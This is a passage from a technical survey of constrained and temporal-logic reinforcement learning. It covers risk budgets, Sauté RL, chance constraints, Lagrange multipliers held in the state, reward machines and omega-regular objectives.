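A failure-probability budget $q$ is the highest probability of failure that the agent may still accept from its current state. The agent doesn't know which state comes next, so it has to decide in advance how much risk to allow in each. Along with an action $a$, it chooses a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

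$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(s') \le \alpha(s') \le 1,$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. When the agent arrives in $s'$, its new budget is $\alpha(s')$.

Suppose a robot has a crash-risk budget of 10% and is equally likely to end up in hall A or hall B. Each hall has a shortcut on which the robot crashes 20% of the time. Taking the shortcut adds 10 to the expected reward in A and 4 in B, and the robot may randomise whether to take it.

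| Budget in A | Budget in B | Overall risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 5 |
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 2 |

With a risk budget of 10% in each hall, the robot can take each shortcut only half the time. The best division gives the whole budget to A, where the robot may then fail with probability 20%, twice the original limit. If it takes the shortcut and survives, its remaining budget is 0, because the 20% chance of a crash used up the budget. An agent with a cost budget, by contrast, keeps any budget it was lucky enough not to use.

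The CVaR method of Chow and colleagues also carries a risk level in the state, but an adversary divides it. Because the agent here chooses both the action and the division, the mismatch that undermined that method doesn't arise.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, used a cost budget to enforce a limit on every run, and not just on average. They divide the remaining budget by $d$, so that it starts at 1 and follows $z' = (z - l/d)/\gamma_l$. They also change the objective once the agent overspends. Written as a reward, it becomes

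$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

for a large number $n$. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent can never get back within its budget.

With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose value is finite is guaranteed to stay within the budget with probability 1 and to earn at least as much as any other policy that does so. For a finite penalty $n$, Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the state and the remaining budget, and that the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. But a finite penalty still allows rare violations. With $n = 200$, overspending just before the last step in one run out of 1,000 lowers the average return by only about 0.2, so the agent will do it for any larger average gain. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

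Sauté RL is a wrapper around the environment that works with existing algorithms. Sootla and colleagues applied it to PPO, TRPO and SAC in a task where the agent swings up a pendulum while limiting its time near an unsafe angle. They tested policies from five training runs on 100 trajectories each. None of the Sauté agents exceeded the budget, while agents trained to keep their average cost within the budget sometimes exceeded it. These tests don't establish that the Sauté policies are safe with probability 1, as Sootla and colleagues describe them, because a policy that exceeded the budget in 0.5% of runs would still have about an 8% chance of passing 500 independent tests.

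In the double pendulum task, average cost was misleading because agents with an average limit kept costs low from some starting positions and exceeded the limit from others. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results. In Safety Gym, where a simulated robot with dozens of sensor readings must reach a goal and avoid a hazard, a few Sauté runs still broke the limit. Most Sauté runs earned as much reward as runs of the average-limit version of TRPO, but a few overcautious ones lowered the mean reward.

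Because the budget is a starting value, one policy can work for several budgets. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Drawing the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 during training made agents safer.

Removing the budget from the state made the double-pendulum agent overcautious, so it left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The removal mattered much less in the swing-up task because every test started from nearly the same position and the agents had used similar amounts of their budgets at any given time. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports that agents in a grid world needed both the extra state and a penalty to perform well while staying within budget.

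### Anytime constraints

Some costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. Limiting the final total is then not enough, because the car must never run out of fuel along the way. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies the requirement that the accumulated cost stay within a budget $B$ at every step, with probability 1.

An agent with a limit on its total cost can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't remember the costs it has already incurred. Suppose the limit is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second step the agent can incur a cost of 1 for a reward of 100. If it remembers the first cost, it can accept whenever that cost was 0, which is half the time. Otherwise it can never accept, because the total might be 2.

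McMahan and Zhu add the accumulated cost to the state and remove every action that might push it over the limit. If a state has no actions left, its value is $-\infty$, so planning avoids it. An optimal policy for the resulting ordinary MDP solves the original problem exactly, and it can be deterministic.

Finding that policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two or more constraints, finding any policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, so approximating the best policy without exceeding the limits is also NP-hard.

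McMahan and Zhu therefore let the agent slightly exceed its budget $B$. Over $H$ steps, they round each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$, which reduces the number of possible totals. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within budget, and it exceeds $B$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Computing it takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and no single cost is too large. Planning with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$ instead guarantees that the agent never exceeds $B$, but the reward can fall sharply. For example, if the only valuable item has a cost of exactly $B$, the agent can no longer take it.

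On random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while an approximate version that allowed a 10% overrun handled 100 steps in two seconds. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) later gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for anytime constraints. The scheme tracks a required value in the state instead of the accumulated cost.

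### Putting a price on failure

Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct their course by checking that the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) wanted spacecraft to plan within such limits themselves. They required the probability of leaving the safe region at any step to be at most $\Delta$.

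The probability of at least one failure is not a sum over steps, so the constraint limits the sum of the failure probabilities at each step instead. This sum is never smaller than the true probability, so limiting it is safe but slightly too strict. For two independent risks of 5%, the sum is 10% and the true probability is 9.75%.

A planner can then divide the total among the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this *risk allocation*. Each constraint gets its own risk bound, the bounds add up to at most $\Delta$, and the planner chooses the division that minimises cost. The idea comes from Ono and Williams (2008).

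Ono and colleagues divide the risk budget by penalizing the agent $\lambda$ for each expected failure. They solve the resulting problem by dynamic programming and adjust $\lambda$ until the total risk is within the limit. In the example of the two halls, the shortcut gains $10/0.2 = 50$ per unit of failure probability in A and 20 in B. Any penalty between 20 and 50 therefore makes the robot take the shortcut only in A, which is the best division of the budget, and the state doesn't need to include a budget. The search for $\lambda$ typically takes 10 to 30 rounds, and the researchers used the method on simulated Mars landings with four million states per time step.

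A penalty does not work for every limit. If the robot's budget were 5%, its best policy would be to take the shortcut in A half the time. But the robot always takes that shortcut if the penalty is below 50 and never takes it if the penalty is above 50. At exactly 50, taking it and skipping it are equally good.

The sum can also be much too strict when failures persist. If a robot has a 2% chance of entering a crater and staying there for five steps, its summed risk is 10%. Adding one bit to the state to record whether a failure has already occurred lets the planner count only the first failure. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses such a bit to solve the problem without this approximation, but warns that the resulting policies can be "controversial". Once the bit is on, further violations don't add to the counted risk, so the agent has no reason to keep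 avoiding hazards.

### Safety during training

If a penalty weight $\lambda$ enforces the limit, the agent may exceed it until the search for $\lambda$ has finished. Storing the failure-probability budget in the state avoids this because the limit then determines which actions are allowed. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) first compute a close upper bound on $\beta$, the lowest achievable failure probability in each state. They then build a shield, which permits only actions and budget divisions that satisfy the two inequalities given earlier. They prove that every memoryless policy on the augmented states respects the limit, so even an untrained agent is safe. The best such policy approaches the true optimum as the bound on $\beta$ tightens.

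The shield requires the designer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by estimating the probabilities and updating the shield during training, but the designer must still know which transitions are possible.

In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) instead use a learned estimate of the lowest expected cost, so safety depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Their agent assigns a budget to each action, and a formula spreads it over the possible next states. They show that this preserves optimality when the environment is deterministic. Unlike Sauté RL, they limit only the expected cost. In their example, the limit is 0.5 and the best policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but some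 runs cost more, so Sauté RL excludes it.

A designer can also limit the probability that a run exceeds its cost budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, store the remaining cost budget in the state and compute the probability of overspending backwards from the last step. They round the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only overstate this probability. The rule for updating the budget is known, so the agent only has to learn the original transitions and can use the same samples at every budget level. They assume a separate solver can find the best policy whose estimated probability of overspending is within the limit, which may be computationally hard.

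### A task that no weighted sum of rewards induces

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which adding the constraints to the reward as weighted terms fails completely. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and gives each place a third of the time.

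Suppose the agent instead maximises a weighted sum, in which a step in $R_0$ is worth 1, a step in $R_1$ is worth $\lambda_1$ and a step in $R_2$ is worth $\lambda_2$.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to $R_0$ every other step | $R_1$ and $R_2$ share half the time but need two thirds |
| One is at least 1 and larger than the other | Avoid the place with the smaller weight | That place gets none of the time |
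| Equal and above 1 | Stay in $R_1$ or $R_2$ | $R_0$ gets none of the time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy ties |

No choice of weights singles out the required behaviour, because the optimal policy is among the best only when both weights are 1, and with those weights all policies are equally good.

### Lagrange multipliers as state

The weights $\lambda_i$ are Lagrange multipliers, the prices that optimisation theory attaches to constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues put them in the state and keep changing them while the agent acts. After each period, or epoch, the update is

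$$\lambda_i' = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(v_i - c_i)\bigr),$$

where $v_i$ is the agent's average reward for requirement $i$ during the epoch, $c_i$ is the required average and $\eta$ is a step size. In the example, $v_i$ is the share of time spent in $R_i$ and $c_i = 1/3$. A multiplier rises while the agent neglects its place and falls when the agent spends more time there than required.

With $\eta = 0.6$ and epochs long enough that travel between places hardly matters, the agent can go through the following cycle.

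| Epoch | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | Stay in $R_2$ |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.65 | Stay in $R_1$ |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ |

After the sixth epoch the multipliers return to their starting values. No single epoch meets the requirements, but over the cycle the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place. The multipliers work as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

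During training, the agent learns the best policy for each of many fixed values of the multipliers. It starts updating the multipliers only when it is deployed, and it must keep updating them for as long as it runs, because stopping would leave it with one of these fixed-multiplier policies, which are inadequate on their own.

Every requirement holds in the long-run average with probability 1 if the agent has learned a best policy for every set of multipliers, some policy exceeds all the requirements, and each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also state that the expected main reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between $c_i$ and $r_i$, the single-step reward for requirement $i$. This bound is correct for one constraint, but with $m$ constraints it should be $m\eta B^2/2$, because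 listing the same constraint $m$ times has the same effect as multiplying the step size by $m$.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee does not cover shorter runs, so this method suits patrolling better than landing a spacecraft.

Two methods extend this idea. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) adjusts a penalty on collisions while a robot navigates a warehouse-like map. At intermediate risk budgets, the robot's average cost was 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy within the budget. The robot did better because switching between policies let it use more of the budget, though some individual runs exceeded it. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation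 and Consensus* (2026) adds multipliers to the state in problems with many agents, which coordinate their multipliers through repeated rounds of communication.

### Planning for a changing price

Calvo-Fullana's agent treats the current multipliers as fixed. Sootla and colleagues argue that multipliers are unnecessary because the agent can track its accumulated cost directly. Their method does this only for limits that must hold on every run, but *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) does it for limits on long-run averages.

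Their state includes the accumulated violation $z$, which rises when the agent falls short of a requirement and falls when it exceeds it. The reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when $z$ is negative, curves upwards at first, and then rises linearly. Its slope is the penalty per unit of further violation, which increases with the accumulated violation up to a fixed maximum. The reward function never changes, so the agent can plan for how its actions will affect this penalty. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, leaving the original total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation.

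Yu and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of learning, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, with high probability. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm in this setting was about $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient in that it runs in polynomial time, but with $S$ states and $A$ actions it still needs on the order of $S^2 A\,T^{5/2}$ operations, or $10^{15}$ times $S^2 A$ for a million steps.

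## How does automaton memory handle temporal objectives?

Many tasks depend on the order in which things happen, which a running total or budget of reward, cost or risk does not record. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a care robot that earns a reward for ensuring a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. For tasks like this, the memory can be the state of a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and moves between them in response to events in the environment.

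### Rewards attached to formulas

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) let a designer attach values to formulas of a temporal logic, and gave an algorithm that converts the result into an ordinary MDP. Their logic describes the past. As *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains, it adds two operators to propositional logic. "Previously $f$" means that $f$ was true one step ago. "$f$ since $g$" means that either $g$ is true now, or $g$ was true at some earlier step and $f$ has been true at every step since.

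These operators can express the coffee task from the first section. The robot earns its reward for serving coffee if "not served since requested" was true one step ago.

To check such a formula, the agent can store one bit per temporal operator instead of the whole history. It updates each bit from the current state and the old bits. For example, "$f$ since $g$" is true now if $g$ is true now, or if $f$ is true now and "$f$ since $g$" was true one step ago. In the coffee task, the bit switches on when someone asks for coffee and off when the robot serves it.

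The 1996 algorithm does a lot of work to make the MDP small, because it was meant for planning methods that list every state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove took the opposite approach in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997). Thiébaux and colleagues describe the 1997 translation as fast but crude, and suited to planning methods that can ignore irrelevant parts of the state.

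### Reward machines and the product MDP

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, brought automata of this kind to reinforcement learning under the name *reward machines*. A reward machine consists of

- a finite set $U$ of machine states, with a starting state $u_0$;
- an update rule $\delta_u$, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest transition;
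- a reward rule $\delta_r$, which gives the reward for that transition and depends on the machine state.

In many versions, the machine reads only a label for each transition, which lists the relevant facts that are true, such as "coffee requested". The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) instead read the environment's state directly and test it against logical conditions.

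The product MDP runs the environment and the machine side by side. It is the general construction from the first section, with $U$ as the set of memory values and $\delta_u$ as the update rule. Its states are pairs $(s, u)$, and the reward is Markov on these pairs. Each policy has the same value as in the original problem, whether the designer discounts rewards or averages them over time.

When a task has finite runs and a finite automaton accepts exactly the successful ones, the task can be written as an ordinary reward on the product of the environment and the automaton. The reward machine has the same states as the automaton. It gives a reward of 1 at the last step if the automaton is in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success, so the reward ranks all policies by how likely they are to succeed.

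If all runs have the same length, discounting scales every policy's value by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If their lengths differ, discounting favours quick successes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, certain success at the end of a 20-step run is worth 0.14, while a 50% chance of success at the end of a two-step run is worth 0.45.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common format into which designers can translate tasks from various formal languages. *RM-VLM* (2026) instead starts from task descriptions in plain English. A single reward at the end of a run gives a learning agent little guidance, so *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a logic in which a run can satisfy a formula to some degree, which lets its monitors give rewards throughout the run.

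### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

Some objectives concern runs that never end. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it drives home.

Because the run is endless, they score it by its limit average, the long-run average reward per step:

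$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right].$$

No Markov reward works here. A car that succeeds must eventually stay at home forever. The finitely many steps before that don't affect its limit average, which therefore equals the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves home fails but has the same limit average, so any reward that makes the successful policies optimal also makes this failing one optimal.

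Every discounted Markov reward has a memoryless optimal policy, but no memoryless policy achieves the objective, so discounting doesn't solve the problem. A memoryless policy leaves home with the same probability every time. If that probability is zero, the car never visits the station; otherwise, it visits infinitely often with probability 1.

A reward machine with three states is enough.

| Machine state | After another visit | Reward per step |
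|---|---|---|
| No visits | One visit | 0 |
| One visit | Two or more visits | 1 |
| Two or more visits | Two or more visits | 0 |

The limit average is 1 for runs with exactly one visit and 0 for all others. Its expected value under any policy is therefore that policy's probability of success, so the machine recovers the whole ordering of policies.

### Rabin automata and end components

The petrol-station task is an omega-regular objective, a condition on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. These objectives include every condition expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always".

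A deterministic Rabin automaton accepts or rejects an infinite run based on which states recur forever, since the run has no last step at which to check for an accepting state. The automaton has a list of pairs $(A_i, R_i)$ of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in $A_i$ infinitely often and every state in $R_i$ only finitely often. For the petrol station, one pair is enough, with $A_1$ containing only the state "one visit" and $R_1$ empty.

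Le and colleagues form the product of the environment with this automaton and look for its *end components*. An end component is a set of product states, with some allowed actions in each, such that an agent using only those actions can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. An end component is accepting if, for some pair $(A_i, R_i)$, it contains a state from $A_i$ and none from $R_i$.

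With probability 1, the states and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component, and the automaton accepts the run exactly when that component is accepting. The best policy therefore maximizes the probability of reaching an accepting component and then keeps visiting the states that acceptance requires. In the petrol-station product, the only accepting component consists of staying at home after one visit to the station.

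### Committing to one component

A reward of 1 for every step in a state that belongs to an accepting component works for the petrol station but not in general, because an accepting component can contain a smaller one that is not accepting.

Suppose a robot must visit a charger infinitely often. In its room it can rest or go to the charger, and from the charger it returns to the room. The room and the charger together form an accepting component, so every step in either earns a reward of 1. But a robot that rests in its room forever also earns 1 per step without ever visiting the charger.

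Le and colleagues fix this with *accepting simple end components*, which allow only one action in each state. Every accepting component contains a simple one. To find it, a designer picks a state with two or more allowed actions, keeps an action that starts a path to an accepting state, deletes another action and removes any states that the agent can no longer reach. Repeating this eventually leaves one action per state.

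If a state belongs to one or more simple components, the machine assigns it one of them. In those states, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent takes the action that the assigned component prescribes. If the agent does anything else there, the machine moves to a state in which all later rewards are 0. For the robot, the simple component prescribes going to the charger and coming back.

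| Behaviour | Charges forever? | Average if every accepting component earns 1 | Average with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | No | 1 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Go back and forth, resting once per trip | Yes | 1 | 0 |

With commitment, a policy's limit average is never higher than its probability of success. Any policy can also be modified to commit once it reaches a simple component, and the modified policy's limit average is at least as high as the original's probability of success. The highest limit average therefore equals the highest probability of success, and any policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

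This recovers the optimum but does not preserve the ordering of policies. The robot in the last row meets the objective with certainty but scores 0, the same as a robot that never charges.

No other reward could recover the whole ordering for this objective under the limit average, even with the full history as memory. The reason is similar to the one given earlier for undiscounted sums. A robot can charge infinitely often but leave such long gaps between charges that its average keeps falling close to the value for robots that stop charging.

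### When the possible transitions are unknown

The construction so far requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, because the possible transitions determine the end components. Le and colleagues show why this matters with an example that we can adapt to the robot.

The robot starts in a hall and, as before, must visit a charger infinitely often. If it enters a side room, it finds a charger there with probability $p$ and otherwise gets stuck without one. If it waits in the hall, a trolley takes it to a charger and back with probability $q$ at each step.

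Suppose $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Entering is certain to succeed and waiting is certain to fail, so a Markov reward must give more per step in the side room than in the hall. If $p$ then falls slightly below 1 and $q$ rises slightly above 0, waiting is certain to succeed, because the trolley keeps coming back, while entering can fail. But the average rewards hardly change, so the agent still enters. Therefore, no single Markov reward works for all values of $p$ and $q$.

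For their main result, Le and colleagues add a record of every product transition seen so far to the machine's state. The machine computes the simple components from this record and assigns rewards accordingly. A flag switches rewards off when the agent departs from the prescribed action, and rewards resume when the agent discovers a new transition.

Until the trolley has come and the robot has returned, the machine gives no reward for waiting in the hall. The record then shows that waiting leads to a charger, and each later step earns a reward of 1. If the trolley never comes, the average reward stays at 0.

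The record can be wrong for a while, because a set of states may look closed until the agent sees a way out. But if the agent keeps repeating the same actions, any possible exit eventually occurs with probability 1. There are only finitely many transitions to discover, so the rewards eventually become correct, and the earlier rewards don't affect the limit average.

They prove that every omega-regular objective has an *optimality-preserving translation* to a limit-average reward machine. In such a translation, the designer can compute the machine from the states, actions, labels and automaton. Whatever the transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the limit average also maximises the probability of success. The machine can be exponentially large because it must record sets of transitions.

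### Why discounting fails

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no such translation exists for discounted rewards, even for reachability objectives, such as "eventually reach the goal", or safety objectives, such as "never enter a dangerous state".

Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. The agent can instead wait in a room where a door to the goal opens with probability 0.001 at each step. Waiting is certain to succeed eventually, but with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortcut has a value of 0.95 and waiting has a value of only 0.09.

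Raising $\gamma$ above about 0.99995 makes waiting the better choice. But if the door opens even less often, the agent prefers the shortcut again. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't be certain that any chosen discount factor is high enough.

The proof extends this to every discounted reward. If the shortcut always works and the door never opens, the reward must favour the shortcut by some margin. Now suppose the door opens so rarely that, by the time it does, discounting has made the remaining rewards smaller than that margin. The waiting room then yields almost the same discounted reward as before, so the agent still prefers the shortcut. If the shortcut now has a tiny chance of failing, this preference is wrong.

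Rewarding the agent for being in the waiting room would not help, because the same reward would be wrong when the door never opens. Memory doesn't help either, and because the proof does not require the machine to be finite, it also rules out rewards that depend on the full history.

### A jump that discounting cannot reproduce

These failures occur because the probability of success can jump when something else changes only slightly. Suppose a robot is in a safe room and must never meet a hazard. At each step it can stay, or move to a second room where a hazard is certain to appear sooner or later. If it stays with probability $x_t$ at step $t$, its probability of success is the infinite product

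$$x_0 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdots$$

A robot that always stays succeeds with probability 1, but one that leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step succeeds with probability 0, because it is certain to leave eventually.

A discounted value, by contrast, changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two policies choose differently with probability at most $\eta$ at each step, their values differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the difference is at most 0.01, while returns can be as high as 100.

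The limit average does jump. If the robot earns 1 per step until it meets a hazard and 0 afterwards, the limit average is 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. This is why limit-average rewards can represent objectives that discounted rewards can't.

Small errors in the agent's model of its environment can have equally large effects. In another example adapted from Alur and colleagues, a robot on a ledge can hold still, which is always safe, or jump, which always destroys it. The robot's model wrongly gives each action a one-in-a-million chance of the opposite result. In the model, holding still forever is certain to destroy the robot eventually, while a jump might land it somewhere permanently safe. The best plan in the model is therefore to jump, even though jumping always destroys the real robot.

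Alur and colleagues call an objective *robust* if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always close to optimal in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety objectives and limit-average rewards are not. They also call a reduction robust if policies close enough to optimal for the new problem are close to optimal for the original one.

They prove that no robust reduction turns safety or reachability objectives into discounted rewards, even if the designer may add memory, actions and random transitions. The only restriction is that each step of the new problem uses at most a fixed number of steps in the real environment. If such a reduction existed, a small error in the model of the real environment would cause only a small error in the model of the new problem. Because discounted rewards are robust, the best policy for the inaccurate model would be close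 to optimal in the new problem and therefore in the real environment, but the robot on the ledge is a counterexample.

The translation of Le and colleagues is robust in this sense, since a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest limit average is also within $\varepsilon$ of the highest probability of success. The two results are compatible because the new problem has limit-average rewards, which are themselves not robust. The translated problem is therefore still sensitive to small errors, which limits what any algorithm can guarantee about learning LTL objectives from finite data.

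### Machines that see only labels

Another theorem from Alur and colleagues seems to contradict Le and colleagues more directly. It concerns the objective of making some fact $b$, such as "at the charger", true infinitely often. No reward machine that reads only labels preserves optimality for this objective in every environment, even under the limit average.

Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 whenever $b$ is true. With the first option, there is a 0.9 probability that $b$ is true at every step and a 0.1 probability that it is never true. With the second, $b is certain to be true at every tenth step. The agent picks the first option because its expected average reward is 0.9 per step, compared with 0.1 for the second, even though only the second is certain to succeed.

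A larger machine could give a reward of 1 at every step until $b$ has been false for $N$ consecutive steps, which handles the example if $N$ is at least 10. But if $b$ is true only once every $100N$ steps, the certain option again earns only about 0.01 per step. Any finite machine that reads only labels treats a long enough gap like a permanent absence.

Le and colleagues avoid this by building a separate machine for each set of states and actions and having it read the whole transition. A machine that can identify the current state can check whether the agent is following a route that leads back to $b$ and give a reward of 1 per step however long the route is, so it doesn't have to count the steps since $b$ was last true.

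Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation exists if it may depend on the states and actions. The theorem of Le and colleagues answers this question.

### Automata that let the agent choose

Many learning methods use *limit-deterministic Büchi automata* instead of Rabin automata. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that passes through accepting states or transitions infinitely often. In a limit-deterministic one, the next state is fixed except at special jumps that the agent can choose to take. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains that these automata suit MDPs because they are almost deterministic and can represent every LTL formula.

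For the objective "eventually, $a$ is true forever", the automaton stays in its first state until the agent jumps to the second. After the jump, the automaton rejects the run if $a$ is ever false, so the agent should jump only when it is ready to keep $a$ true from then on. The jump is an extra action in the product MDP, so the agent chooses when to jump as well as how to act, much as an agent with a failure-probability budget also chooses how to divide the budget.

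Some automata with choices can't be used this way because the right choice may depend on random events that haven't happened yet, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. An automaton is *good for MDPs* if the agent can always choose without knowing future events and without lowering its probability of success. Some limit-deterministic automata have this property.

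The designer still has to turn acceptance into a reward. In one method that Alur and colleagues describe, each visit to an accepting state ends the run in success with a small probability $1 - \lambda$, and the agent maximises the probability of success. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often succeeds with probability 1, while a run that visits them only $k$ times succeeds with probability $1 - \lambda^k$, which is close to zero if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1.

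How close $\lambda$ must be to 1 depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose one policy meets the objective half the time. Another keeps reaching accepting states, but after each one it has a 0.1% chance of getting trapped forever, so it is certain to fail eventually. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.91. The first scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.999.

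Similar methods that use discounted rewards have the same limitation. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* lists a method with two discount factors that preserves optimality only if the factors are high enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an additional assumption, that a suitable discount factor and upper bound on rewards exist. These theorems are consistent with the impossibility results because the right parameters can differ between environments.

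Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting by restricting the problem. They consider environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and objectives that a satisfying run still meets when any finite sequence is added before it. The best probability of meeting such an objective is then always 0 or 1. The agent never has to weigh frequent but uncertain success against rare but certain success, so a reward of 1 for every accepting transition is enough.

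Even if the agent can move freely in the environment, it may be unable to do so in the product. For example, suppose the objective is "eventually $a$ is true forever, or eventually $a$ is false forever". Once the automaton enters the part that checks one of these conditions, it cannot switch to the other. Standard average-reward algorithms need free movement in the product, so Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its starting state for a penalty. Past mistakes then don't matter, because no finite beginning of a run affects whether the objective is met.

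The penalty for a reset must be large enough, and the required size again depends on the transition probabilities. The guarantee also covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. For the objective "eventually, $a$ is true forever", a policy with extra memory could keep $a$ true for one step, make it false and reset, then do the same after two steps, three steps and so on. The resets become so rare that they don't lower the average reward, but the agent never meets the objective.

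In experiments, the method reliably learned optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the agent could not move freely in the product. It also trained about as fast as those methods did when they could restart the environment.

Other recent work trains one agent to follow many LTL instructions instead of building a new policy for each. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) builds a limit-deterministic automaton for each unseen instruction and describes the current automaton state to the policy as sequences of logical formulas. This form of memory keeps its meaning across tasks, whereas an arbitrary state number would be useful only for the automaton it came from. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) also uses these automata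 to train agents on many instructions.

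## Which objectives need unbounded memory?

A finite automaton can record whether someone has asked for coffee, but it cannot keep a count that has no upper limit. Suppose an agent can borrow any number of tools from a store and must later return exactly that many. The environment's state shows whether the agent is borrowing or returning, but not how many tools it has taken.

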